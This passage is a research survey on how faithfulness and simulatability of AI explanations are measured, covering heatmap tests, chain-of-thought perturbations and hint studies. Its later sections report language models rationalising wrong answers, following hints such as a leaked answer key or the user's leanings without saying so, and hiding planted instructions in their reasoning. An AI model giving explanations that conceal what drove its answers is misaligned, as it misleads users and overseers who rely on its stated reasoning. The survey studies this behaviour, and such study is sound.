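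Scoring is also difficult because methods can measure different things. Suppose a model's output is 5*a* + *b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 2. The output is more sensitive to *a*, because a small change in *a* has five times the effect of the same change in *b*. But *b* contributes 2 to the total and *a* only 0.5, so setting *b* to zero has the larger effect. A heatmap of contributions will therefore do better on a deletion test than a heatmap of sensitivity, though both describe the model correctly. *A Unified Study* argues for this reason that a test is fair only if its goal is compatible with the method's.

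### Retraining the model and randomising its weights

A test known as ROAR addresses the problem of unfamiliar inputs by retraining. Researchers compute a heatmap for every image in the dataset, blank out the 10% of pixels the heatmap marks as most important, and train a new model from scratch on the altered images. They then compare its accuracy with that of the original. A large drop suggests that the blanked pixels held information the task requires. The test takes a lot of computation because researchers must train a new model for every proportion of pixels removed.

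Retraining also means that the result describes a new model rather than the original. The original model may have recognised birds by their beaks. If the new model can recognise them equally well by their wings, removing the beaks will not lower accuracy, even though a heatmap that highlighted the beaks was right about the original. Retraining also cannot assess the explanation of a single prediction, because its result is an average over a dataset.

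Some versions of pixel flipping also measure accuracy instead of the model's confidence, which makes the score depend on the gold labels again. If a prediction is already wrong, removing the evidence behind it cannot lower the accuracy. It might even correct the mistake and raise the accuracy, which would count against a heatmap that had identified the cause of the mistake. Versions that track the model's confidence in the predicted class avoid this problem.

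Another test changes the model instead of the input. Researchers replace the model's learned weights with random numbers, either all at once or one layer at a time, and compute the heatmap again. If the heatmap looks much the same, it depends little on what the model learned. An edge detector fails this test because it doesn't use the model, though its output can look convincing because it traces the outlines of objects. The test requires no gold label, but a method can pass it and still be inaccurate, since a heatmap can change with the weights without describing them correctly.

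*A Unified Study* altered photographs, with changes too small for people to see, so that an untrained VGG-16 network classified them correctly 99.956% of the time. On the original photographs, the untrained network was right 0.102% of the time and the trained network 72.230%. Grad-CAM highlighted the objects neatly for the trained network but not for the untrained one, although the photographs looked the same and the answers were correct. The untrained network's heatmaps are bad when judged by plausibility, but they are probably more faithful than neat outlines would have been, because a network that has never learned what a dog looks like has no reason to rely on the dog.

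### Tests for written explanations

An explanation written as a sentence does not rank pixels or words, so researchers need other ways to test whether it is true of the model. One is to change the input slightly, such as by inserting a word. If the prediction changes, the new explanation should mention that word.

Suppose the model that predicted "negative" is then given "The plot rarely drags but the acting is superb" and predicts "positive". Its explanation is that the acting is superb. The original review also praised the acting, so the acting alone cannot account for the change. The explanation fails the test because it leaves out "rarely". Here the change corrects a wrong prediction, but the test would work equally well if the change made a correct prediction wrong.

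The original version of this test required a separate neural network to find suitable insertions for each model and dataset. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) uses a simpler version that puts random adjectives before nouns and random adverbs before verbs. In both versions, an insertion that leaves the prediction unchanged provides no evidence about faithfulness. An explanation can also pass too easily, for instance by repeating the whole input.

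A related test for chains of thought inserts a hint, such as a remark that suggests a particular answer. If the hint changes the model's answer but the chain of thought does not mention it, the chain counts as unfaithful. In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object that this test confuses an unfaithful explanation with an incomplete one. A short text must leave out most of what a network computes, and the steps it does include may still have contributed to the answer. Zaman and Srivastava found that on questions requiring several steps of reasoning, many chains that failed the hint test passed other tests; in some models, more than half did. In the 2026 version, they add that failing to mention the hint is not enough to prove a chain unfaithful, though they do not regard all chains of thought as faithful.

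Researchers can also tamper with the chain of thought. For example, a model might be asked for the total when a customer buys three $12 tickets with a $5 discount. The model writes that three tickets cost $36, that the discount brings this to $31, and that the answer is 31. Four common tests check whether the answer depends on the written steps.

| Test | What researchers do | Result that counts as faithful |
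|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cut the text off after "$36" and make the model answer | The answer changes |
| Adding mistakes | Change "$36" to "$38" and let the model continue | The answer changes |
| Filler tokens | Replace all the steps with dots | The answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the first step and let the model continue | The answer stays the same |

The first three tests share a serious fault, because an unchanged answer doesn't show that the model ignored its steps. A capable model can work out that the answer is 31 from the question alone. If it still answers 31 after researchers replace the steps with dots, it may have ignored the steps the first time too, or it may have used them then and redone the sum during the test. When researchers add a mistake, the model may notice it and return to the right figure. By the test's standard, the text would have had no influence,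 although the model must have processed it to correct the mistake. The easier the question is for the model, the less researchers can learn from these tests.

A changed answer is also ambiguous. Zaman and Srivastava note that text cut off in the middle may be incomplete or nonsensical, which could disturb the model just as a photograph covered in dots does. Even if the model does depend on its chain of thought, the tests do not show that it uses each step as the text describes.

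*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026) describes an alternative that leaves the text unchanged. Researchers can train a model to forget the information in a reasoning step and then measure how much its prediction changes. For example, if a chain of thought says that race tracks are not in yards, they try to remove that fact from the model. This makes it harder for the model to recover the missing step by itself. The method works only if the training removes that fact and little else, because general damage to the model could also change its prediction.

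Another alternative, CC-SHAP, estimates how much each input word contributed to the answer and to the explanation, then compares the two patterns, leaving the explanation unaltered. If the answer depended mainly on "drags" and the explanation mainly on "superb", the score will be low. A high score shows that the same words influenced both, but not that the explanation describes their influence correctly.

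### Disagreement between the tests

The many tests of faithfulness often disagree. Barr et al. (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, compared tests of feature attributions for data in tables and found that the tests gave conflicting results, which left users unsure which explanation to choose.

The problem is at least as bad for free text. In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) applied two recent faithfulness tests to explanations that four language models had written for their own answers. On 310 common-sense questions from ECQA, the tests disagreed on an average of 48.3% of the explanations, ranging from 35.8% for Mistral 7B to 54.2% for Llama 3.3 70B. The average across all six datasets was 50.4%. A test that passed explanations by coin toss would disagree with any other test half of the time, so this is about as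 little agreement as one could expect from unrelated tests.

One of the two tests edits the explanation as little as possible so that it supports a different answer. The model is then given the question and the edited explanation in a new session. If the model switches to the new answer, the original explanation counts as faithful.

The other test averages three scores. For the first, the model writes questions based on the explanation and then judges whether the explanation answers them. For the second, the explanation is again rewritten to support a different answer, to check whether the model changes its answer. For the third, the model lists the five most important words, and researchers delete them to check whether the model detects that it no longer has enough information.

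Neither test closely matches the definition of faithfulness. If a model's answer changes after it reads an edited explanation, then such text can influence the model, but the model may have reached its original answer without an explanation. Questions based on an explanation mostly measure how much information it contains. Dhaini and colleagues acknowledge that their tests do not directly reveal the hidden process behind an answer.

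Part of the disagreement also comes from how they turned the second test's average into a verdict. They counted an explanation as faithful if its score was at or above the 75th percentile for that model and dataset. This should pass about a quarter of the explanations, but for Llama 3.3 70B on ECQA, 131 of 310 explanations passed this test and failed the other, so at least 42% passed it. Many scores must therefore have been tied at the cut-off. A different cut-off would change the rate of disagreement, but not necessarily lower it.

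Wrong predictions complicate the result further. Dhaini and colleagues wanted to use the explanations as worked examples in prompts, so when a model answered a question wrongly, they had it write a new explanation for the gold label. This is sensible for a worked example, but the new explanation supports an answer the model did not originally give, so testing it cannot show whether the model's explanation of its own mistake was faithful.

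The choice of test affected how useful the selected explanations were as examples in prompts. On school mathematics problems, Dhaini and colleagues compared prompts containing the highest-scoring explanations with prompts containing randomly chosen ones. Mistral 7B's accuracy was about 6 percentage points lower with explanations selected by the three-part test, and about 41 points lower with those selected by the other test. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy was more than 30 points higher with either test's selections. The tests are therefore not interchangeable, but these results don't show which is better at detecting faithfulness, since a faithful explanation need not be a helpful example.

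*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reaches a similar conclusion by training models to do better on one faithfulness test and checking whether they also improve on others. It interprets the tests as measuring different aspects of faithfulness and recommends using several together. This is a charitable explanation of why the tests disagree, since some may simply be poor. To find out which, researchers need explanations whose faithfulness they already know.

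### Checking the tests against known reasons

*From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* points out that nobody has a true record of a model's reasoning, so every test is a proxy. Zaman and Srivastava got round this by changing the information in models. For a question such as "Is Paris the capital of France?", they made two edited versions of a model, one with the information that the capital is Berlin and the other with the information that it is London. Both should answer "No", but for different reasons. The explanation "No, because Berlin is the capital of France" is then faithful for the first version and unfaithful for the second.

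Given a faithful explanation and an unfaithful one, a good test should score the faithful one higher. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of pairs where it does the test's diagnosticity. A test that produced random scores would have a diagnosticity of 0.5.

In this example, the answer "No" and the explanation about Berlin are both wrong, but the explanation is faithful because the edited model relied on that false information. The example also undermines an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg found behind many tests, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. The two models here give the same answer for different reasons by design.

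Besides fact-checking, the tasks were completing analogies, counting objects of a certain kind, and answering questions that require several steps. The table shows the diagnosticity of the tests for chains of thought, first for Qwen 2.5 7B and then for Gemma 2 9B.

| Test | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
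| Filler tokens | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
| CC-SHAP | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

Each test failed to do significantly better than chance in at least one of the eight columns of results. Paraphrasing was the most consistent. It was significantly better than chance in five columns, but even there it picked the right explanation only slightly more often than chance. Other tests varied widely. For example, replacing the steps with dots identified the faithful explanation in 82% of fact-checking pairs for Qwen and 28% for Gemma. No test was significantly better than chance on the questions that require several steps, where chains of thought should matter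 most. Using larger versions of Qwen, with up to 72 billion parameters, did not clearly improve the results.

The word-insertion test had a diagnosticity of 0.000 in every task, which is mainly evidence that a pass-or-fail test is too coarse to separate a faithful explanation from an unfaithful one. The two explanations often get the same result, and the formula counts a tie as a failure. The tests in the table don't have this problem because Zaman and Srivastava measured how far the model's probabilities moved. When they scored the same tests as pass or fail, the figure for early answering on Qwen's fact-checking pairs dropped from 0.752 to 0.030.

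The known reasons are also only as reliable as the edits. In the main experiments, the researchers edited the models by putting new facts in the prompt, and they wrote the explanations themselves to match. To check whether the edits had worked, they measured how well the edited model predicted each explanation, expecting it to predict the faithful one better. It did so for nearly all fact-checking pairs but for fewer than half of the analogies, probably because the new facts conflicted with very familiar ones. Failed edits may therefore explain poor results on analogies. The fact-checking results are harder to dismiss, and they show that the same faithfulness test could succeed with one model and fail with the other.

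*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* reviews some of the other ways researchers have obtained known cases. Shen and colleagues (2025) had experts label chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful. Researchers can use these labels to check tests on ordinary model outputs, but the labels are open to Jacovi and Goldberg's objection that people cannot see the process they are judging. Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by constructing tasks in which the model's output can reveal which intermediate computations must have taken place. In principle, a puzzle could have two methods of solution that lead to different final answers, so the answer would show which method the model used. A chain of thought that described the other method would be unfaithful, and no one would have to judge this by reading it. However, few real questions have this property,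 and a test that works on such puzzles might not work elsewhere.

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* (2026) combines both approaches. It uses human labels to assess a score based on removing steps, and it also builds a collection of 2,379 genuine chains of thought and 898 cases in which a hint changed the model's answer. In the hint cases, researchers know at least one cause of the answer because they added the hint themselves.

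## Simulatability: whether the explanation lets someone predict the model

An explanation can describe a model accurately and still be useless to the person reading it. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023), in *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, point out that a network's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, yet nobody could read them and guess what it will answer. Simulatability measures whether an explanation helps with that guess. An observer, who may be a person or another model, tries to predict the model's output without the explanation and then with it:

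simulatability gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

A reader's guess counts as right if it matches the model's output, regardless of the gold label. NLX-GPT's two mistakes show how this separates simulatability from plausibility. The model answered "no" to the question about the toilet and explained that "there is dirt all over the seat". A reader will guess "no" from that explanation, so it succeeds, although the toilet was clean. When asked whether it was summer, the model answered "yes" because "there is snow on the ground". There was snow, but the explanation fails because a reader will guess "no".

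An explanation can also help an observer predict a model's output without describing how the model produced it. Suppose a model classifies film reviews as negative when they are long, and its explanations quote complaints, which long reviews tend to contain. Observers who see a complaint will guess "negative" and will often match the model's prediction, even though the complaints didn't influence it.

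In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), Hase and Bansal used two kinds of test that Doshi-Velez and Kim had proposed in 2017. In forward simulation, the observer predicts the model's output for a given input. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and an explanation, then predicts the model's output for an altered version of the input.

### An observer who already knows the answers

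Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and the observer knows the subject well enough to give the gold label every time. Without any explanation, the observer predicts that the model will give the gold label and is right 90 times. An explanation can improve the observer's predictions only on the ten questions the model got wrong.

Now suppose the explanations let the observer predict four of the ten wrong answers, but one odd explanation of a correct answer makes the observer expect a mistake the model did not make.

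| Predictions | Matches without explanations | Matches with explanations | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 right | 90 | 89 | −1.1 points |
| 10 wrong | 0 | 4 | +40 points |
| All 100 | 90 | 93 | +3 points |

Filtered scoring averages over correct predictions only, so it keeps just the first row. The observer's accuracy there is already 100% without an explanation, so no explanation could improve it, and these helpful explanations look slightly harmful.

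Even the overall gain of 3 points looks small, because the observer could have gained at most 10. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by dividing the gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (0.93 − 0.90) / (1 − 0.90) = 0.30

Hase and Bansal dealt with the problem by using equal numbers of right and wrong model predictions, so an observer who always guesses the gold label scores only 50%. With the rates in the table, the gain on such a mix would be about 19 points instead of 3. The 3-point gain estimates how much the explanations help in ordinary use, while the 19-point gain gives more weight to the model's mistakes. Gains from studies with different mixes are therefore hard to compare.

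Hase and Bansal tested 32 students on two models, one that classified film reviews and one that predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Before seeing explanations, the students correctly predicted the review model's output about 63% of the time and the income model's about 71% of the time. In 20 comparisons of five explanation methods, only two showed a significant gain, and chance alone would produce about one. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on the income data, and a method that shows the most similar case the model has learned raised it by nearly 10 points on altered inputs. The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the model made its prediction, but Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with more accurate guesses.

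### Explanations that give the answer away

Forward simulation has a loophole when the observer has to guess the same prediction that the explanation is for, because an explanation that only states the answer, such as "the answer is no", would get full marks. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, call this label leakage. In one of their examples, the question is what runners who push themselves too hard might be prone to, and the options are passing out, death and exhaustion. The model's explanation, "if you are running too hard, you are likely to be exhausted", reveals its answer.

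They do not consider leakage a fault in itself. By their estimate, human explanations leaked about 85% of the time for common-sense questions and 97% of the time for pairs of sentences. But they wanted to know whether an explanation offers anything beyond the answer, so they designed a leakage-adjusted score. The observer is a language model that they trained to predict the outputs of the model under study. The calculation has three steps:

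1. Show the observer each explanation without the input. If it guesses the output, the explanation counts as leaking.
2. Calculate the simulatability gain separately for the explanations that leak and those that don't, comparing the observer's accuracy on the input alone with its accuracy on the input plus the explanation.
3. Average the two gains, giving both groups equal weight.

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak, and they raise the observer's correct guesses on those 80 cases from 60 to 80, a gain of 25 percentage points. The other 20 explanations lower its correct guesses from 14 to 12, a loss of 10 percentage points. The plain gain over all 100 is 18 percentage points, but the adjusted score is the average of the two changes, (25 − 10) / 2 = 7.5.

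The adjustment can turn a high score into a low one. For the sentence pairs, one model's explanations let the observer predict 94% of its outputs, but their adjusted score was −16 points because the few explanations that did not leak the output were misleading. This model wrote its explanations without taking its own prediction into account. The adjusted score does not penalise a model for writing an explanation to fit a prediction. Models that did this scored higher on both datasets, and the best of them scored about as high as human explanations did.

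Equal weighting also makes the score unstable when nearly all explanations leak. If 97% do, the remaining 3% determine half the score. To check the automatic observer, three of the researchers took its place for 600 examples. Their judgements of leakage correlated with the observer's at 0.53, but their scores for individual explanations correlated at only 0.29.

An earlier study counted as success something close to what Hase and colleagues control for. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) showed people up to three fragments of a text that an explanation method had picked as evidence for a prediction. People guessed the text's class without seeing the rest of it. The explanation earned credit when the guess matched the model's prediction, even if that prediction was wrong.

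This design avoids the problem of observers knowing the gold label, because they can't work it out from a text they haven't seen. It is also harder for the explanation to restate the answer than it would be in free text, because the fragments have to come from the input.

They used 100 product reviews, which the model classified as positive or negative, and 100 abstracts of scientific papers, which it sorted by field. The model had misclassified half of the texts in each set, all with more than 90% confidence. A confident match scored 1 and an unsure match 0.5, a confident mismatch scored −1 and an unsure mismatch −0.5, and "no preference" scored 0. The table shows average scores for four of the nine methods. Grad-CAM-Text is a version of Grad-CAM for words, and DeepLIFT traces the output back through the layers of the network.

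| Method | Reviews, right predictions | Reviews, wrong predictions | Abstracts, right predictions | Abstracts, wrong predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| Grad-CAM-Text | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| DeepLIFT (phrases) | 0.47 | −0.01 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Random words | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.09 | 0.04 |

DeepLIFT looked like a weaker version of LIME on correctly classified reviews, but it did no better than random words on misclassified ones, where LIME did almost as well as it had on the correctly classified reviews. A study that excluded misclassified reviews would have missed this.

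The scores do not show that LIME is more faithful. If the model misclassified a review because of a brand name, a faithful method would show the brand name, but people could not guess the predicted class from it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni themselves describe the task as a test of how well explanations justify predictions.

In another of their tasks, people guessed the gold label of texts that the model had classified with low confidence. They saw the predicted class and evidence for and against it. LIME's score on reviews was 0.50 when the model was right but −0.45 when it was wrong. The two tasks are not directly comparable because they used different texts and showed people different information. Still, an explanation that leads people to the model's answer tends to lead them away from the gold label when the model is wrong.

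### Predicting the model on altered inputs

Counterfactual simulation largely avoids leakage, because the observer already knows the model's answer to the original question and has to predict its answer to a different one. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" to "Can eagles fly?" and explains that all birds can fly. An observer would infer that it also answers "yes" to "Can penguins fly?"

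They measure two properties of such explanations. One is precision, the share of follow-up questions on which the observer's inference matches the model's actual answer, counting only questions that the explanation helps the observer answer. If a language model writes ten follow-up questions, the observer can infer an answer to six, and five of those match the model's answers, then precision is 5/6, or 83%.

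Generality is one minus the average similarity between the follow-up questions that the observer can answer. Similarity can be measured, for instance, by the words two questions share. If three such questions have pairwise similarities of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the average is 0.3 and generality is 0.7. "Humans do not consume meat" is more general than "Muslims do not consume pork" because it applies to a wider range of questions.

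Neither measure uses the gold label. An explanation that implies the model will say penguins can fly is precise if the model does say so, even though that answer is wrong, and imprecise if the model correctly says they can't.

If a benchmark required a correct prediction, its designers would also have to choose whether that means the model's original answer or its follow-up answer. Dropping items where the original answer was wrong would keep the eagle question, which tests whether the explanation lets someone predict the model's mistake about penguins, but dropping items where the follow-up answer was wrong would remove that test.

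Chen and colleagues measured the precision of explanations by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On yes/no questions that require several facts, precision was about 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Chains of thought were not clearly more precise than explanations written after the answer. As a check, the researchers took questions that a model had answered correctly and made it justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%.

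Precision was almost unrelated to plausibility. Its correlation with people's plausibility ratings was about 0.02, although the raters' scores correlated with each other at about 0.38. In one case, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca and explained that pork is not commonly eaten in Morocco. This sounds reasonable and suggests that pork belly would be hard to find there too, but GPT-4 answered "no" when asked whether it was.

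A precision of 80% is less impressive than it sounds, since a coin toss would match half of all yes/no answers. Precision also doesn't show how well the observer would have predicted the model without the explanation, so Mayne and colleagues measure how much the explanation improves the observer's predictions.

Open-ended tasks are harder to test because many outputs can fit the same explanation. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to news summaries and medical suggestions. Explanations helped people predict the summaries but left much room for improvement on the medical suggestions. The results suggest that the test suits skill-based tasks better than knowledge-based ones.

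### Do language models' explanations help predict them?

The most favourable evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues. They tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on questions such as whether a patient has heart disease. For each question, they chose a second case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age. Five other models then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case, with and without its explanation of the first. Across 7,000 pairs of cases, explanations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, depending on the model being explained. The normalised gain was 11% to 37%.

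Some of this gain has little to do with a model's knowledge of itself, apparently because an observer can learn a lot from any competent argument for the same answer. Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one by a model from a different family that had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, from 35.9% to 31.7% in the largest case. A model's own explanations were consistently better, but about nine tenths of the gain remained with the replacements.

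Between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It let the car continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but swerved when the men and women swapped places.

Explanations may improve people's predictions less than language models'. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up yes/no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a scale of 1 to 5. When two language models made the predictions instead, explanations raised the weaker one's accuracy by about 30 percentage points on average and the stronger one's by about 15, since the stronger one already predicted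 more answers correctly without them.

Hong and Roth also measured how often these two observers repeated GPT-4's original answer. On follow-up questions written by language models, explanations changed this rate by less than 10 points overall, but reduced it by 20 to 30 points when the original answer was wrong. Explanations of wrong answers therefore changed the observers' guesses most, though not necessarily for the better.

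Training a model to write more predictive explanations has had a modest effect. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) rewarded chains of thought that helped an observer predict the model's answers to related questions. They kept only questions on which the model and the observer disagreed about the correct answer, so the observer could not succeed by giving its own answer. Training gpt-oss-120b this way raised the observer's accuracy by about 2 points.

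The least favourable results come from behaviour that is hard to predict. In *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026), an AI agent searched models' responses, mostly to real users' prompts, for unexpected behaviour and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of numbers that a short piece of code could return, making this mistake in 26 of 30 attempts. The code's two parameters were named "max" and "min", and when the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake occurred only once in 30 attempts. Attributing the mistake to the names would have let an observer predict this change, but that explanation could earn credit only if the benchmark scored explanations of wrong answers.

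Karvonen and colleagues used thousands of these investigations to train models to explain their own behaviour. The models' explanations helped weak observers predict the effects of further edits but misled strong observers with confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

The choice of cases may account for much of the difference from Mayne and colleagues' results. A stated rule about age and heart disease is likely to hold for a similar patient. A mistake caused by a parameter's name is harder to anticipate, and an explanation that attributes it to a sensible-sounding rule will mislead the observer.

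## Post-hoc rationalisation of wrong answers

Suppose a user asks a language model for the total price of three $12 tickets after a single $5 discount. The model writes that the tickets cost $38 and that the discount brings this to $33, then gives $33 as its answer. The correct answer is $31. If the model multiplied wrongly and then subtracted 5 from the result, its chain of thought accurately describes how it reached the wrong answer.

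Now suppose the user had added "I think it's 33", and the model took its answer from that remark. It then wrote a first step that gave 38, so that subtracting 5 would give 33. The text is the same as before, but it is now a post-hoc rationalisation, which is a justification for an answer that the model reached in some other way.

People who assume that wrong answers usually come with invented reasons will see little point in scoring those reasons for faithfulness. That assumption can be tested, but reading the explanation is not enough to test it, as the two versions of the ticket sum show.

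### Rationalisation and its neighbours

An honest error is a wrong answer that the stated reasoning actually produced, as in the first version of the ticket sum. "Honest" here means only that the text matches the computation. The explanation is faithful even though it contains a false step, and a developer who read it would learn that the model multiplies badly. The rationalised version would lead the same developer to look for a fault in the model's arithmetic, when the user's remark caused the wrong answer.

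An explanation can come after the prediction and still be accurate. Researchers often call heatmaps "post-hoc" purely because of this timing. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) defines post-hoc reasoning as reasoning that a model generates after the conclusion is already established. A chain of thought can be post-hoc even when its steps precede the answer on the page, because the model may have settled on the answer before writing the first step. The paper adds that post-hoc reasoning can still be faithful. For example, a model might work out 36 − 5 internally and then write down the same steps.

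When a model gives the same answer with and without a chain of thought, researchers often take this as a sign of post-hoc reasoning. *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers stayed the same mostly on questions where the model already had a strong belief about the answer, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more likely where its belief was weak.

Finally, a rationalised answer can be right. If the user had written "I think it's 31", the model could have copied that and produced a flawless derivation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a real case, in which Lindsey and colleagues traced the internal computation Claude 3.5 Haiku used to add 36 and 59. Part of it worked like a lookup table, with a component for adding "something near 36 to something near 60". When asked how it had got the answer, the model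 described adding the digits column by column and carrying the one. The total was right and the method the model described works, but the description left out the lookup. Dropping wrong predictions from a benchmark therefore does not remove all rationalisations.

### The human parallel

People also give reasons that did not cause their choices. Nisbett and Wilson reviewed the evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one of their studies, shoppers compared four pairs of stockings without knowing that the pairs were identical. They preferred the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None mentioned position when explaining their choice, and nearly all denied its influence when asked directly. Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by thinking of a plausible cause, without access to the actual one.

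In 2005, Johansson, Hall and colleagues demonstrated what they called choice blindness. They showed participants two photographs of faces, asked which was more attractive, then handed them the chosen photograph and asked them to explain the choice. In some trials they used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected one. Participants missed most of these swaps and explained a choice they had not made, sometimes citing a feature that only the rejected face had and that therefore could not have been their reason.

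Hint tests for language models use the same logic, since researchers know a cause of the answer that the explanation may leave out. Similar results would not mean that people and models produce explanations in the same way.

### Biased prompts and unacknowledged hints

Turpin, Michael and colleagues ran an experiment similar to the stocking study on language models in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). As Barez and colleagues describe it, they reordered the options in a prompt's multiple-choice questions so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks. The models wrote detailed justifications for the wrong answers and never mentioned the position of the options.

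*Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) illustrates the effect with a question about whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. When option B was "plausible", the model chose B and explained that throw-ins are common in football. When B was "implausible", it still chose B but explained that midfielders like Silva do not usually take throw-ins. Either explanation could pass for the model's real reasoning if read alone, but comparing them suggests that the model chose the letter first and then justified it.

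In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues tested two newer models trained to reason at length before answering. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. The chains of thought that didn't acknowledge the hint tended to be longer, so a more detailed explanation was not more likely to be faithful.

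Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions without a hint and then with each of six hints. For every question, Young picked one of the three wrong options at random and made all six hints point to it. In 10,276 cases, a model switched from its first answer to the wrong one suggested by a written hint. The table shows how often the chain of thought acknowledged the hint. It omits the sixth hint, which only moved the target option to first place, because that hint rarely led models to switch to the target.

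| What the hint told the model | Answers changed | Hint acknowledged |
|---|---|---|
| It chose this option in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this option is right | 2,034 | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this option as the answer | 1,531 | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expects this option | 2,829 | 77.7% |
| Someone obtained this option by unauthorised access to the answer key | 3,232 | 79.4% |

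Models acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of cases overall, ranging from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. In the remaining 3,115 explanations, they argued for a wrong answer without acknowledging that it came from the hint. Since every hint pointed to a wrong option, a benchmark that excluded wrong predictions would have had no explanations to score.

The rates depend heavily on how researchers measure them. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice its score in the 2025 one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. Within the study, the judge used for the table assessed whether the reasoning depended on the hint, while a second method accepted any recognisable mention of it. The second method raised the overall rate to 82.6% and the rate for the professor hint from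 53.9% to 97.3%. A model can mention a professor's opinion and then write a derivation that appears not to use it, and researchers disagree on whether that counts as disclosure.

People who see only the final answer learn even less. In a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the answers shown to the user did.

Zaman and Srivastava object that an explanation that omits the hint may only be incomplete, so the omission does not prove rationalisation. Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests may overstate the problem, but they cite a case with stronger evidence. Lindsey and colleagues gave a model a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation in which a cosine came out as 0.8, the value it needed to finish at 4. The researchers analysed the model's internal computation and found that it had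 worked backwards from the hint to get the 0.8. This let them observe the rationalisation directly, but such analyses are laborious and cover few examples.

Recent models' explanations still omit influences on their answers. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested 15 models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, on questions of opinion, such as how a county board should vote on resettling refugees, with prompts that also revealed the user's leanings. They counted only cases where the model took no firm position without this information, then checked whether the chain of thought contained an explicit decision to suit the user. For every model, such statements were less common when the information came through a tool, such as an email search, than when the same words were in the user's message.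 The gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1 32B. Opinion questions have no gold label, so a score that requires a correct prediction cannot be calculated for these explanations.

Researchers can also plant the cause of an answer in the model's reasoning. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) did this by inserting text, such as an instruction to avoid mentioning Lincoln, and checked whether the model disclosed it. With extreme inserted reasoning, the disclosure rate was 17.9% for Qwen3-235B, 5.1% for DeepSeek-R1 and 1.0% for Qwen3-8B. With plausible reasoning, the rate rose to 14.2% for Qwen3-8B and 35.3% for DeepSeek-R1.

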